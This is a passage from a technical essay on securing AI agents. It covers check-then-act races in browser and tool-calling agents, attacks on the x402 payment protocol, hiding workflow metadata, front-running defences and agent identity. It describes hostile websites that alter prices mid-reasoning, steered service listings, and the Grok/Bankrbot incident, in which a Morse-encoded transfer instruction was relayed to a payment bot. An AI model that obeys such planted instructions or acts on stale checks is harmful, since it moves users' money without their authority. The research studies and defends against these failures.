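The agent's check was correct at the time, and no document contained a planted instruction. The payment went to the wrong account because the settlement agent looked up the account again after the check. If the manufacturer's agent had put the checked number in the payment request, the change to the database would not have affected the payment. A similar problem occurs with files. A program may check that a user is allowed to write to a file and then open the file by name, but between the two steps an attacker can make the name point to another file. The usual remedy is to keep a reference to the file itself instead of looking up its name twice.

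This remedy doesn't work for every fact. A ticket's price or a supplier's ownership can change no matter how carefully the agent recorded it, so the agent has to check again or accept the risk.

### Slow models and stale screens

An ordinary program can act almost immediately after a check, but an AI agent has to wait for its language model to choose the next step. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each step typically takes 5–15 seconds for an agent that uses a web browser. Meanwhile, the page keeps running, so its prices, advertisements and buttons can change.

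The gap between checking and acting can cause errors even without an attacker. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but a later change to the screen made it invalid. They used 100 desktop tasks to test agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Stale actions made up 17.4% of the agent's steps with a large model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and 17.2% with a smaller one, Qwen3.8-27B.

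NightWatch is a small model designed to reduce the risk that an agent acts on an outdated view of the screen. It monitors the screen while the agent's main model reasons. It can cancel reasoning that a new dialog or error has made obsolete, discard a click whose target has changed, and prompt the agent to look again as soon as the screen stops changing. In one colour-matching game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to produce a click on a cyan square. By then the squares had rotated and the click would have landed on an orange one, so NightWatch discarded it.

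On the desktop tasks, NightWatch cut stale steps to 8.3% with the large model and 11.8% with the smaller one. However, the large model's success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Most stale steps in this test probably did little lasting harm, since an agent that misses a button can often click again, whereas an agent that pays the wrong account may not be able to reverse the payment.

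NightWatch also doesn't speed up the main model. If a page changes faster than the model can answer, every observation is out of date by the time the agent acts.

### Websites that change at the right moment

A hostile website can exploit this delay just by making a small, plausible change after the agent has looked and before it acts. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that can use a browser, assuming that the attacker controls a website but not the agent, and plants no instructions.

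In one test, the user told each of ten agents to buy a plane ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page first showed $500, then raised the price to $700 while the agent was reasoning. All ten agents bought the ticket anyway. In other tests, a subscription pop-up appeared over the link the agent was about to click, or a one-time password expired before the agent submitted it.

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) resisted the five cases in which something moved or appeared on the screen, because they select an element of the page instead of clicking at a position. Selecting an element didn't help when the button stayed in place and the price beside it changed, and these three agents failed in the remaining nine cases.

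Nine of the 14 cases ran on pages that the researchers had built and timed. The other five ran on real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance, where nobody was attacking the agents. In two of these five, the agent failed if it reported a share or Bitcoin price that had since changed, a mistake that a person reading the price aloud might also make. The study therefore shows that agents readily act on old information, but it does not show how often a website could profit from this.

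Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of an atomic operation, one that combines the check and the action so that nothing can happen between them. A browser treats an agent as another source of clicks and keystrokes, and gives it no standard way to pause the page while it chooses its next action.

### Checking again just before acting

As a remedy, the researchers added a monitor that records changes to a page's structure, text and layout while the model is reasoning. Just before the agent acts, the monitor checks this record. If it finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

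The monitor was tested on one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, with each of the 14 cases run ten times. Every case led to at least one failure without the monitor and none with it. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A written warning to the model to be careful about page updates made no difference, because the model still chose its action from an old view of the page.

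The re-check doesn't close the gap completely, because about 0.13 seconds pass between the final inspection and the action. The researchers estimated an attacker's chance of hitting this window by assuming that the agent's planning time is spread evenly between *a* and *b* seconds. If the window lasts *w* seconds and the attacker can make one change, the best chance of success is

*w* / (*b* − *a*) = 0.13 / (15 − 10) = 0.026

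or 2.6%. In practice, attackers did worse. A change at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random time in 3 of 1,000. These are good odds for one user, but a website that many agents visit could try the same trick on all of them.

False alarms may be a bigger problem in daily use. Many pages refresh their advertisements constantly, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can trigger pauses, though they don't report how often. Su and colleagues provide some evidence that false alarms reduce task success. They tested an earlier method, PUSV, which compares pixels before each click, on 49 tasks with changing web pages. With PUSV, the success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% for the large model and from 34.7% to 32.0% for the smaller one. These differences are close to the variation between runs, but they attribute them to PUSV's inability to tell a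 harmless refresh from a change that affects the click.

A page monitor also can detect only changes that reach the browser. If a seller changed a price on its server without updating the page, the monitor would miss it. In the deposit workflow, the new account number is in a database, so the agent would have to read the record again to notice the change.

### Checks and actions in separate tool calls

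Agents that never open a browser have the same weakness when one tool call reads a fact and a later call relies on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied this using AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The researchers kept the 66 ordinary tasks that needed at least two tool calls, and judged by hand that 56 of them contained a possible check-to-use gap. The count measures exposure, because a task qualified if a change between the calls could matter, even if no attacker had made one.

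The researchers tried to reduce the exposure at three stages of a task. Before the agent planned anything, a language model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, perhaps because the original requests were so specific that they left the agent little choice.

One detection method used GPT-4o to judge from the tool descriptions which pairs of tools could form a risky check and action, and a monitor then watched for these pairs as the agent worked. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% of those the agent planned. Tool descriptions don't include what the user wants, so they aren't enough to determine whether a change between two calls would matter.

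Tool fusing was more effective at shortening the gap. A fused tool runs two calls as one operation, without returning to the language model in between. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. But the model can't interpret the first result before the second call runs. For the deposit, a developer could write a fused tool that looks up the supplier's account, compares it with the number in the contract and pays only if they match. A tool that reads a contract, judges whether its terms are acceptable and then pays would still need a language model to make that judgment before the payment.

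With all three measures in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of steps the agent carried out) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to five of the 66 tasks. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks. The automatic monitor may explain the difference, because a monitor that catches 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight. The 12% and 8% therefore probably include only the vulnerabilities that the monitor detected, and the true shares may be much higher.

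### Paying over x402

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a single web request without opening an account. Its name comes from 402, a long-unused web status code that means "Payment Required". Agents typically pay small sums, such as one cent for a weather report, in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, describe the intended order:

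1. The agent asks a server for some data. The server replies with code 402 and states the price, currency, recipient and deadline.
2. The agent signs an authorisation for the payment and sends its request again with the authorisation attached.
3. The server asks a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain on its behalf, to verify the authorisation.
4. If it is valid, the server asks the facilitator to settle the payment, and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain.
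5. After settlement, the server delivers the data.

Verification shows only that the payment looks acceptable, and the money doesn't move until settlement. To respond quickly, a server may deliver the data after step 3. Even a settled transfer isn't immediately final, because a blockchain sometimes replaces its most recent blocks, which can remove the transfers in them. Each later block, called a confirmation, makes this less likely.

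Li and colleagues describe five attacks.

| Attack | What happens | Who loses | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service for a failed payment | The server delivers before the payment is final, and the payment then disappears | Seller | Up to 5.18% of requests, using modelled failures |
| Pre-empted settlement | Someone else submits the buyer's authorisation before the facilitator does | Buyer, who pays but gets nothing | Worked against a live service on a test network |
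| Replay | The buyer sends one authorisation many times at once | Seller | 248 deliveries for one payment |
| Cached response | An intermediary stores the paid data and gives it to others | Seller | All 1,000 unpaid requests served in one set-up |
| Steered selection | Misleading listings draw agents to the attacker's server | Buyer | 69–72% of choices, depending on the model |

The researchers ran more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations, using Base Sepolia, a public test network whose coins have no value, and blockchains simulated on their own computer. They also probed four public services. The paper's description of the set-up shows that these services ran on the test network, so the attacks took no real money, although the introduction calls the services "production".

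The 5.18% rate of unpaid deliveries is weak evidence about real blockchains because the researchers assumed a 5% chance that the chain would drop a payment. They saw no payments dropped this way on the test network during the study. The rate rose from 4.70% to 5.18% when they doubled the network delay, but with 5,000 requests per condition this difference could easily be chance. The result does show that an honest facilitator doesn't prevent unpaid deliveries if the server treats its first answer as final. With a dishonest facilitator that approved everything, every delivery went unpaid.

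Waiting for confirmations largely prevents this loss but slows the service down. With a new block every two seconds, the median wait for a final payment was 6.0 seconds with three confirmations and 25.1 seconds with twelve. Li and colleagues recommend at least three confirmations for purchases under $1 and at least twelve for those above $10. A seller of one-cent weather reports might prefer losing an occasional cent to making every buyer wait, but a supplier expecting an €80,000 deposit would hardly notice a 25-second delay.

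Pre-empted settlement works because anyone who sees the signed authorisation can submit it. In the test, the researchers copied an authorisation and sent it to the blockchain themselves. The buyer's money moved, but an authorisation works only once, so the facilitator's attempt failed and the server refused to deliver. The authorisation fixes the recipient, so an outsider gains nothing directly, but a dishonest seller could collect the payment this way and claim that it had failed. A gateway that terminates the TLS connection could also copy the authorisation.

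A replay attack exploits the gap between when a server checks that an authorisation is valid and when it records the authorisation as used. The researchers sent 1,000 copies of one authorisation to a live test service at the same time. In the round with the most deliveries, the service returned the paid data for 248 copies, while the blockchain recorded one payment of $0.001. A server can prevent this by recording each authorisation as used, in a single operation, before it delivers anything.

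Caching can expose paid data when an intermediary's software stores it like any other web page. When nginx, a common program, was set to store responses, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the paid data. None received it when the server marked its responses as not to be stored.

Steered selection happens before any payment and isn't really a check-to-use attack. It resembles the planted text of earlier sections, because the attacker writes a description that appeals to the agent. Tests used three language models and a simulated search over a catalogue of x402 services. Attackers could also win more often just by adding listings. An attacker with five ordinary-looking listings won 60.2% of choices, compared with 27.5% for an attacker with one.

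### Flaws in deployed x402 software

Li and colleagues also audited three software kits that developers use to add x402 to their services, and found that none tied a payment to the item the buyer had chosen. On one test service, an authorisation for one item also worked for three others. Coinbase's kit settled the payment before delivering, but waited for only one confirmation. A Python kit from another developer could send the purchased data before trying to settle the payment.

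The researchers reported their findings to Coinbase privately, but their paper mentions no reply or fix, and no public response is known. An audit by the security firm Cantina records fixes to one of the x402 payment contracts, but the fix it describes concerns how Coinbase deploys the contract, not who may submit a buyer's authorisation.

A later study, *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), examined 15 major facilitators and found 31 vulnerabilities, which suggests that the problems extend well beyond these three kits. It traces the vulnerabilities to inconsistent rules for when a payment counts as "paid" or "safe to settle", and recommends a common set of security rules. A flaw in a facilitator can affect many sellers at once because they rely on its answers.

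Some sellers may choose to deliver before they are paid. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* describes a "deferred" option, in which the server accepts a signed promise to pay and collects the money later, for example once a day. The seller knowingly gives the buyer credit, as many businesses do when they send an invoice. A seller that mistakes verification for payment and delivers at that point also gives credit, but without having decided whom to trust or how much it can afford to lose.

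### Making the check part of the action

In the browser tests, the tool calls and most of the x402 attacks, the system checks and acts in separate steps, and somebody else can intervene between them. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, argues that researchers have obscured such similarities by studying check-to-use gaps and threats to MCP separately. The paper also compares the problem to a flaw, since fixed by Anthropic, that let Claude Code run code from an untrusted project before the user had answered a prompt asking whether to trust it. The comparison is loose because Claude Code acted before the check was complete, not after a checked fact had changed.

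Faster models, fused tools and last-moment checks shorten the gap. To close it, the system that carries out the action also has to enforce the condition. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept a click together with a condition, such as "only if this button and price are unchanged", and refuse the click if the condition no longer holds. Li and colleagues propose that a buyer's authorisation name the facilitator allowed to submit it, and that the payment contract reject anyone else. One of the x402 contracts they examined already does this.

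The manufacturer's agent could ask the settlement agent to pay the deposit only if the account number on file still matches the one that was checked. The settlement agent would then have to send the money to the number it had just compared, without looking it up again. A condition on the supplier's ownership would be harder to enforce, because the screening firm holds that information and the bank holds the money. Unless one system can control both the information and the money, the supplier's ownership could still change between the screening firm's last answer and the transfer.

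## Hiding the pending workflow

Checking the supplier again doesn't stop a rival from paying its own deposit first. The rival needs to know that the manufacturer is about to pay a deposit, so the defence is to hide the metadata that encryption leaves visible.

### Five properties

Dangol lists five properties that would keep this metadata from outsiders.

| Property | Meaning | What it withholds, and from whom |
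|---|---|---|
| Unlinkability | An observer can't tell whether two interactions involve the same agent | Lasting identifiers, mainly from network observers and relays |
| No central observer | No single vantage point sees more than a small fraction of all connections | The whole communication graph, from any one company |
| Deniability | An interaction leaves no record that proves to others that a particular agent took part | Proof of participation, from a participant that keeps or shares logs |
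| Metadata minimisation | Sizes and times no longer distinguish one interaction from another | Size and timing, from network observers and relays |
| Discovery privacy | A lookup doesn't reveal the skill sought, the agent chosen or the connection that follows | Search terms, from the registry |

To achieve unlinkability, the manufacturer's agent would use a new identifier for each interaction. A relay that carried both requests then couldn't tell that the screening agent and the contract reviewer had the same client. For metadata minimisation, the agent would split its messages into equal-sized cells and send them at a fixed rate. For discovery privacy, it could get the reviewer's address from a business partner instead of searching a registry.

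Even when all cells are identical, longer messages need more of them. If a cell holds 1,024 bytes, a 1,900-byte screening request needs two and a 48,000-byte contract needs 47. Hiding the number of cells requires cover traffic, dummy messages sent so that real ones don't stand out. Dangol's argument for perfect hiding depends on cover traffic, although it isn't one of the five named properties.

Deniability limits what somebody can prove afterwards, not what an observer can recognise in time, so it does little against pre-emption.

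### Why one visible clue can be enough

Dangol describes perfect hiding as a guessing game. An observer names two workflows, such as the deposit and a contract review that leads to no payment. Someone tosses a coin, runs one of the two over the protected connection and hands the observer the metadata. The observer then guesses which one ran. Its advantage is

|2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1|

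An observer who is right half the time has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The connection hides workflows perfectly if no observer has an advantage above 0 for any pair of workflows.

Fresh identifiers stop an observer from telling workflows apart by their identifiers. Padding hides differences in message size, a fixed sending schedule hides differences in timing, and constant cover traffic hides differences in the number and direction of messages. With all of these measures, the observer receives the same kind of record whichever way the coin fell. If the deposit still needs more messages than the review, the observer can tell them apart by counting messages.

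This conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, as Dangol acknowledges. It also concerns the worst case. If one clue stays visible, an observer can tell some pair of workflows apart, but a rival may not care about that pair. How much an observer learns from the clue in practice depends on the traffic.

### Defending the recorded workflows

Dangol first applied the defences to A2A-MetaTrace, his set of 270 workflows recorded from sample agents. He altered the recordings to match what an observer of protected traffic would see, then measured recognition again. He calculated the capture ratio, which compares an attacker's choice of targets with random and perfect choices, for an attacker who has seen the whole workflow.

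| Defence | Accuracy compared with random guessing | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 times | 0.63 |
| Fresh identifiers | 6.0 times | 0.61 |
| Metadata minimisation | 4.2 times | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.5 times | About 0 |

Dangol attributes the weak effect of fresh identifiers to the single orchestrator in these recordings, but this can't be the whole explanation. With sizes and times hidden, the classifier still did 4.2 times as well as guessing, and adding fresh identifiers reduced it to the level of guessing. So the identifiers they replaced must have carried a usable signal, which was redundant while sizes and times were visible. A company that tested fresh identifiers alone might wrongly conclude that they were useless.

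Cover traffic wasn't necessary here because the recordings treated each streamed reply as one message, so message counts differed little. Neither defence changed how accurately the workflow could be inferred from the registry's view, and that accuracy fell to chance only with discovery privacy.

### Tor, Nym and a padding layer

Dangol also tested the defences over working A2A connections, because altered recordings don't show how much a defence slows a real connection. He used his six classes of constructed workflow, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

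He compared ordinary HTTPS with two anonymity networks, Tor and Nym, and with a padding layer of his own. Tor sends traffic through several relays to hide where it comes from. Nym is a mixnet, whose relays also mix packets from many senders and add dummy traffic. The padding layer puts all traffic into cells of equal size and sends them at fixed intervals.

| Connection | Accuracy with lasting identifiers | Accuracy with fresh identifiers | Time per workflow |
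|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.26 seconds |
| Tor | 0.98 | 0.65 | 5.89 seconds |
| Nym | 0.97 | 0.73 | 8.26 seconds |
| Padding layer | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.62 seconds |

The padding layer alone did nothing to hide the class, because the identifiers still revealed it. When combined with fresh identifiers, the layer hid the class better than both anonymity networks did, with a fraction of their delay.

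Nym does poorly in the comparison because the observer is at the edge of the application, where messages enter or leave the network in their original sizes. The operator of a tunnel exit would see the same thing. An observer inside the network would see mixed packets, and Dangol rates mixnets as strong against such an observer. The test shows that an anonymity network doesn't protect a workflow from whoever handles the messages as they enter or leave it, but not that Nym would fail against the manufacturer's internet provider.

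He also says that Nym's delay is too long for any interactive workflow. That may be true of chat, but many deployed agents already take minutes to respond, and a buyer of machine parts could probably wait another eight seconds.

### Oblivious HTTP

Oblivious HTTP is an internet standard that hides a client's address from the server it contacts. *RFC 9458*, by Thomson and Wood, describes how it divides information between two intermediaries, a relay and a gateway. The client encrypts its request for the gateway and sends it to the relay, which has the client's address but can't decrypt the request. The relay forwards the request to the gateway, which can decrypt it but doesn't receive the client's address. This works only if the relay and gateway don't share their information.

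The gateway's access to the content is a problem for the contract review if another company runs the gateway, because that company can read everything. If the reviewing firm runs its own gateway, nobody new reads the contract.

Thomson and Wood also caution that the protocol is useful only for applications that don't carry state from one request to the next. An A2A task carries state. When the manufacturer's agent asks whether the review has finished, it has to name the task, which lets the gateway link the new request to the old one.

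Dangol ran A2A over Oblivious HTTP and added defences one at a time.

| Configuration | Accuracy (random guessing: 0.17) |
|---|---|
| Oblivious HTTP alone | 0.65 |
| With the padding layer | 0.52 |
| With cover traffic and fresh identifiers as well | 0.30 |
| The same, if the classifier ignores timing | 0.17 |

With the protocol alone, the registry could identify the workflow no better than by chance, but the traffic was still recognisable because the protocol doesn't pad or pace messages. Padding hid the size of the messages but not how many there were. The full defence used about 13 times the original data and took 11 times as long. Dangol attributes its remaining leak to timing differences of less than a millisecond, which appeared because the client, relay, gateway and agent all ran on one computer. He expects normal timing variation on a real network to hide these differences, but hasn't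 tested this.

### The cost of hiding more

Testing against a fixed classifier may make a defence look stronger than it is, because attackers can also record protected traffic and train on it. Better classifiers have defeated several defences that once seemed to hide website visits adequately. Dangol therefore trained a second classifier on the protected traffic and gave it features that padding can't remove, such as the number of messages in each stage. Accuracy against the padding layer with fresh identifiers rose only from 0.32 to 0.36.

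He then used this stronger classifier to compare defences by the data they add. All the figures are for the same HTTPS capture.

| Defence | Accuracy (random guessing: 0.17) | Data sent, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.0 times |
| Rounding sizes up to a power of two | 0.99 | 1.5 times |
| Bursts of dummy messages | 0.98 | 1.2 times |
| Fresh identifiers and metadata minimisation | 0.37 | 4.9 times |
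| Constant-rate cover traffic | 0.23 | 16.2 times |
| Constant-rate cover traffic and fresh identifiers | 0.17 | 16.2 times |

The low-overhead measures did almost nothing to hide the pending workflow. Hiding it completely took about 16 times as much data, because every workflow had to produce the same stream of cells.

Whether the extra data matters depends on the workflow. If the deposit workflow normally sends about 58 kilobytes, 16 times as much is less than one megabyte, which is trivial for an €80,000 payment. It would matter more to a firm that handles millions of small lookups a day. The multiplier also depends on which workflows have to look alike. If a two-line stock query must be indistinguishable from the review of a 300-page contract, the query needs as many cells as the review. A company could send less data by making workflows look alike only within groups, but an observer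 would then learn which group a workflow belongs to.

### Hiding the task and preventing pre-emption

In the live test, with the properties combined, the classifier was still right 37.5% of the time, more than twice as often as guessing. But the capture ratio fell to 0.02. With six equally common classes, this means that about 18 of every 100 workflows the attacker picks are real targets, compared with 17 if it picks at random. The observer could still learn something about the company's business, but the attacker gained almost nothing by acting on it.

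Dangol's explanation is that the capture ratio depends only on the attacker's surest predictions, and the defence makes these little better than the rest.

The gap may have a simpler cause. It also appears in his generative model, where the capture ratio is for an attacker who decides after the first fifth of each workflow, while the accuracy figure seems to be for complete workflows. If he measured the live figures in the same way, much of the gap would come from how little the padded opening reveals. An attacker could still infer a complete workflow's class from its number of messages, but too late to use it.

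On either explanation, privacy is lost even if the observer recognises the deposit a week later. But to prevent pre-emption, the manufacturer has to hide only what is visible before the payment takes effect.

The results of the live race for a scarce slot, which Dangol also ran with a padded opening, support this account.

| Scenario | Captured without padding | Captured with padding | Captured without metadata |
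|---|---|---|---|
| Resource race | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Discovery poisoning | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Bid pre-emption | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

One defence was enough here because the attacker's only clue was the size and timing of one worker agent's replies. The deposit workflow would give an attacker more clues because it involves three firms with different addresses.

### When only some agents adopt the defence

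The manufacturer can't protect its whole workflow alone, because the specialists have to support the same connection. Dangol modelled an ecosystem in which some of the agents receiving requests use fresh identifiers and metadata minimisation. When a quarter of the receiving agents used them, accuracy didn't fall, because a partly protected workflow has a recognisable pattern of its own. Accuracy fell to 0.91 when half took part and 0.79 when three-quarters did, and reached 0.375 only when all of them did.

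This fits poorly with his deployment plan, in which agents in sensitive fields opt in while others keep their faster connections. If only payment and legal agents pad their traffic, an observer can infer from the padding that something sensitive may be under way. If a group of firms that deal mainly with one another all padded their traffic, a workflow that stayed inside the group would have full protection. An outsider would still see that the group was active, unless its members also sent cover traffic when idle.

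### Markets that hide pending trades

Cryptocurrency markets have been trying to hide pending actions for longer than agent developers have, and against attackers who are known to exist. In a commit-reveal scheme, a trader first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the order and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the order from the code, and the trader can't change the order later because it would no longer match the code. Once the commitment has its place in the queue, the trader reveals the order and the number. *SoK* (2026), a survey of front-running and its remedies, lists the drawbacks: an extra round of messages, more delay, and the need for rules to handle traders who never reveal or whose reveal somebody blocks.

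The supplier of the machine parts could use a similar rule and reserve the batch for the first buyer to commit, as long as the deposit follows within an hour. The manufacturer could then commit before it contacts the screening agent, and a rival who recognised the later steps would already be behind it in the queue. The supplier would need to charge for unused commitments, or buyers would reserve batches before deciding whether they wanted them. This rule would make recognising the workflow less useful to a rival without hiding it.

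Encrypted queues apply the same idea to every trade. The sender encrypts a transaction, and nobody decrypts it until the network has fixed its place in the order. Two draft proposals would add such a queue to Ethereum. *EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026) describes one called LUCID, which keeps contents hidden until the scheduling decision is final. *EIP-8105* (Luhn, 2025) would let users choose the source of the decryption key: a committee whose members must cooperate, protected hardware, or delay encryption, which anybody can undo after enough computing time.

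*Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) explains that this works because an attacker who learns of an order only after the batch has closed can't trade on it in that batch, unless the rules allow late trades or conditional trades prepared in advance. *Themis Consensus Extension v1* (2026) adds that cryptography isn't enough, because the key holders may have reasons to decrypt early or collude with traders.

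Today most protection comes from private channels, which send a transaction directly to the parties who assemble blocks instead of to the public queue. *Hegota Headliner*, which argues for LUCID, objects that users must then trust third parties with unencrypted transactions. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this trust sometimes fails. In *No Place to Hide*, they searched three years of trades on six blockchains for sandwich attacks on transactions that had some protection against front-running.

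| Blockchain | Sandwich attacks found | Where the protection failed |
|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | Validators at first, later mainly trading applications |
| Tron | 38,567 | Attackers won races in a queue ordered by arrival time |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | Auctions that show pending trades to selected traders |
| Base | 1,889 | A software fault, and victims who traded predictably |
| Arbitrum and Monad | None | – |

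The attackers made more than $346 million after fees, almost all of it on Solana. The count depends on rules for telling an attack from ordinary trading, such as counting only bots with at least 100 apparent sandwich attacks. On Ethereum, Heimbach and colleagues found another 2,576 attacks on private transactions that probably became public when the network discarded a block containing them.

Partial protection still made attacks harder. On Ethereum, 91.9% of attacks on private transactions made a profit before fees, compared with 98.9% of attacks in the public queue. Only 0.25% of the attacks on private transactions fitted tightly around the victim's trade. The absence of attacks on Arbitrum doesn't prove its design is safer, because Base uses a similar one.

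The predictable victims on Base are the closest case to a recurring agent workflow. Their attackers didn't need to see a pending trade because they could predict it from the victims' past behaviour. The attacks on Base earned only about $2,400 in total after fees, but they show that hiding messages doesn't stop attackers from predicting regular behaviour. If the manufacturer orders parts on the first Monday of every month, a rival can prepare for that Monday without any traffic analysis.

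### How much a hidden trade may reveal

Few systems hide everything, so it would help to know how much can leak before an attack becomes profitable. In *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, Lin, Li and Lai (2026) answer this for sandwich attacks on an exchange that keeps the product of its two holdings constant. (A mempool is a queue of pending transactions.) In their model, the attacker knows the direction of the victim's trade and how much price movement the victim will tolerate, but knows only a range for the trade's size.

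Only the bottom of the range matters for a guaranteed profit. A given first trade by the attacker worsens the price proportionally more for a small order than for a large one. To be sure that the exchange doesn't cancel the victim's order, the attacker has to limit its first trade to what the smallest possible order would tolerate. If *X* is the pool's holding of the currency the victim pays with, *τ* the tolerance and *ℓ* the smallest possible order, the guaranteed profit before costs is

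*τℓ*(*X* + *ℓ*) / (*X* + *τℓ*)

In the earlier example, the pool has $1,000,000 and the victim accepts up to 5% fewer tokens. If the attacker knows that the order is at least $50,000, it can guarantee itself about $2,600, whether the order's upper limit is $60,000 or $600,000. If it knows only that the order is at least $1,000, it can guarantee itself about $50.

An attack also costs some amount *c*. If *c* is small compared with the pool, the guaranteed profit exceeds this cost when *ℓ* is above roughly *c*/*τ*. For a cost of $100, the exact threshold in this pool is about $1,996, and it rises to about $4,976 at a tolerance of 2%. A trader who accepts less price movement can therefore safely reveal a higher minimum.

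The threshold rules out attacks that are profitable at every possible order size, but not attacks that are profitable on average. An attacker who expects mostly large orders may still attack an order it knows nothing about. Hiding the order's direction is a stronger defence, because no single first trade can worsen the price for both a buyer and a seller. The calculation ignores exchange fees, which would make attacks less profitable if the fees are not added to the pool's holdings.

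Hiding an order also doesn't prevent others from profiting after it executes. A $100,000 purchase in this pool moves the pool's price away from prices elsewhere, and a trader who moves it back could earn up to about $9,100. This isn't pre-emption, because the trader acts after the victim has received its tokens.

Lin and colleagues don't model agent workflows, and their formula doesn't apply to machine parts. But a supplier's rival also has to cover its costs, so a leak that makes it slightly better informed may not be worth acting on.

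### The objection from identity

The case against hiding agents is that someone has to be accountable for what they do. A supplier wants to know who is ordering, a bank has to know whose account to debit, and an auditor needs a record. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies selling identity systems for agents treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement.

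Dangol encountered this conflict when he designed a private connection for A2A. An early version of the specification from Google required all communication to run over HTTP or HTTPS. The current version allows other connections, but Dangol found three unstated assumptions about identity in it.

- A client that wants notifications has a lasting address where others can reach it. This is fairly easy to avoid, because the client can fetch its updates or open a tunnel and receive them there.
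- A client proves who it is, for example with a certificate. This is the real conflict, because a client that presents the same certificate each time is linkable.
- A skill belongs to an agent at a permanent address. The client can keep using that address if it fetches the Agent Card through Oblivious HTTP, which hides the lookup from network observers.

For authentication, he proposes tokens like those of Privacy Pass, an existing standard. An issuer checks the manufacturer once and signs a batch of tokens without seeing their final form. When the agent redeems one, the contract reviewer can verify the issuer's signature and see what the client may do, but neither the reviewer nor the issuer can tell which client the token came from.

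That could be enough for a sanctions check or a contract opinion, although the contract names both parties anyway. The settlement agent still has to know whose €80,000 it is sending. But the manufacturer can hide the workflow from an outside rival without being anonymous to the settlement firm. It could use a fresh identifier on the network and identify itself inside the encrypted message. Unlinkable tokens are needed for the stricter aim of protecting against specialists who might compare their logs.

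A registry that scored agents by watching all their dealings would be incompatible with unlinkability. Dangol offers two ways to establish reputation without a public history. Two agents can build trust from their past dealings with each other, or an agent can show a signed statement that it completed a number of tasks at a certain quality, without revealing for whom. But a new agent has no statements to show, and other agents can leave out unfavorable ones.

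Deniability is harder to justify for payments. If the supplier takes the deposit and denies having agreed to anything, the manufacturer will want the transferable proof that deniability removes. A payment workflow could omit deniability, since it does little to prevent pre-emption.

He and colleagues propose to keep identity available to the courts and hidden from everyone else. They argue that monitoring, reputation and preventive controls are useful, but that someone who has been harmed needs a reliable way to trace the action to a legally responsible person. In the Chinese national system they describe, the police ministry knows the person's verified identity and a second state agency knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither can name an agent's owner alone, but a legal authority can compel both. The designers described their own system before its launch and reported no measurements.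 They acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone.

This system wouldn't provide unlinkability in Dangol's sense, because each agent receives a lasting, nationally unified address, and a service can connect all the calls in which the same agent proves its identity. The owner's name stays hidden, but a recurring workflow could remain recognisable. He and colleagues note that attaching proof of identity to more actions makes more of them traceable, but also makes the agent easier to follow.

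Other work on agent identity also uses lasting identifiers. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) combines A2A with identifiers that others can look up and a signed "badge" for each agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lets an agent choose which attributes to disclose, but every disclosure within a domain carries the same unique identifier. An observer who sees it can link the disclosures, however few attributes they contain.

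*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) comes closer to reconciling the two aims. Its method would let an agent prove that a specific request satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts behind the proof. The manufacturer's agent might show that its principal had approved a deposit of this size without revealing who approved it or the full budget. The paper stresses that proving a request was authorised doesn't prove it was carried out, so the manufacturer would still need separate evidence that the money had moved.

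Credentials for agents share a limit with AP2's signed payment records. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards and gaps, notes that no current agent credential can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or the result of manipulation.

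## Limiting what a message can authorise

A credential can prove who sent a request, but a genuine sender may still ask for something the agent shouldn't do. A safer rule is to treat every message as information or a request, never as authority to act. That authority has to come from the principal, by a route the sender doesn't control.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a theft that broke this rule twice. An attacker sent a digital membership token to the cryptocurrency wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the token's arrival raised Grok's permissions. The attacker then asked Grok to decode a Morse code message. It contained a transfer instruction, which Grok passed to Bankrbot, a program with direct access to a wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion tokens, worth about $150,000 in total.

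### A permission for one payment

Least privilege means that a program has only the permissions it needs for its current task. The contract-review agent needs to read one contract and doesn't need to order payments. The settlement agent needs to make one payment, which doesn't require standing access to the manufacturer's whole account.

A capability is an unforgeable permission for a stated action. For the deposit, the manufacturer's finance system could issue a capability with these terms:

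| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier's account number, from the manufacturer's own records |
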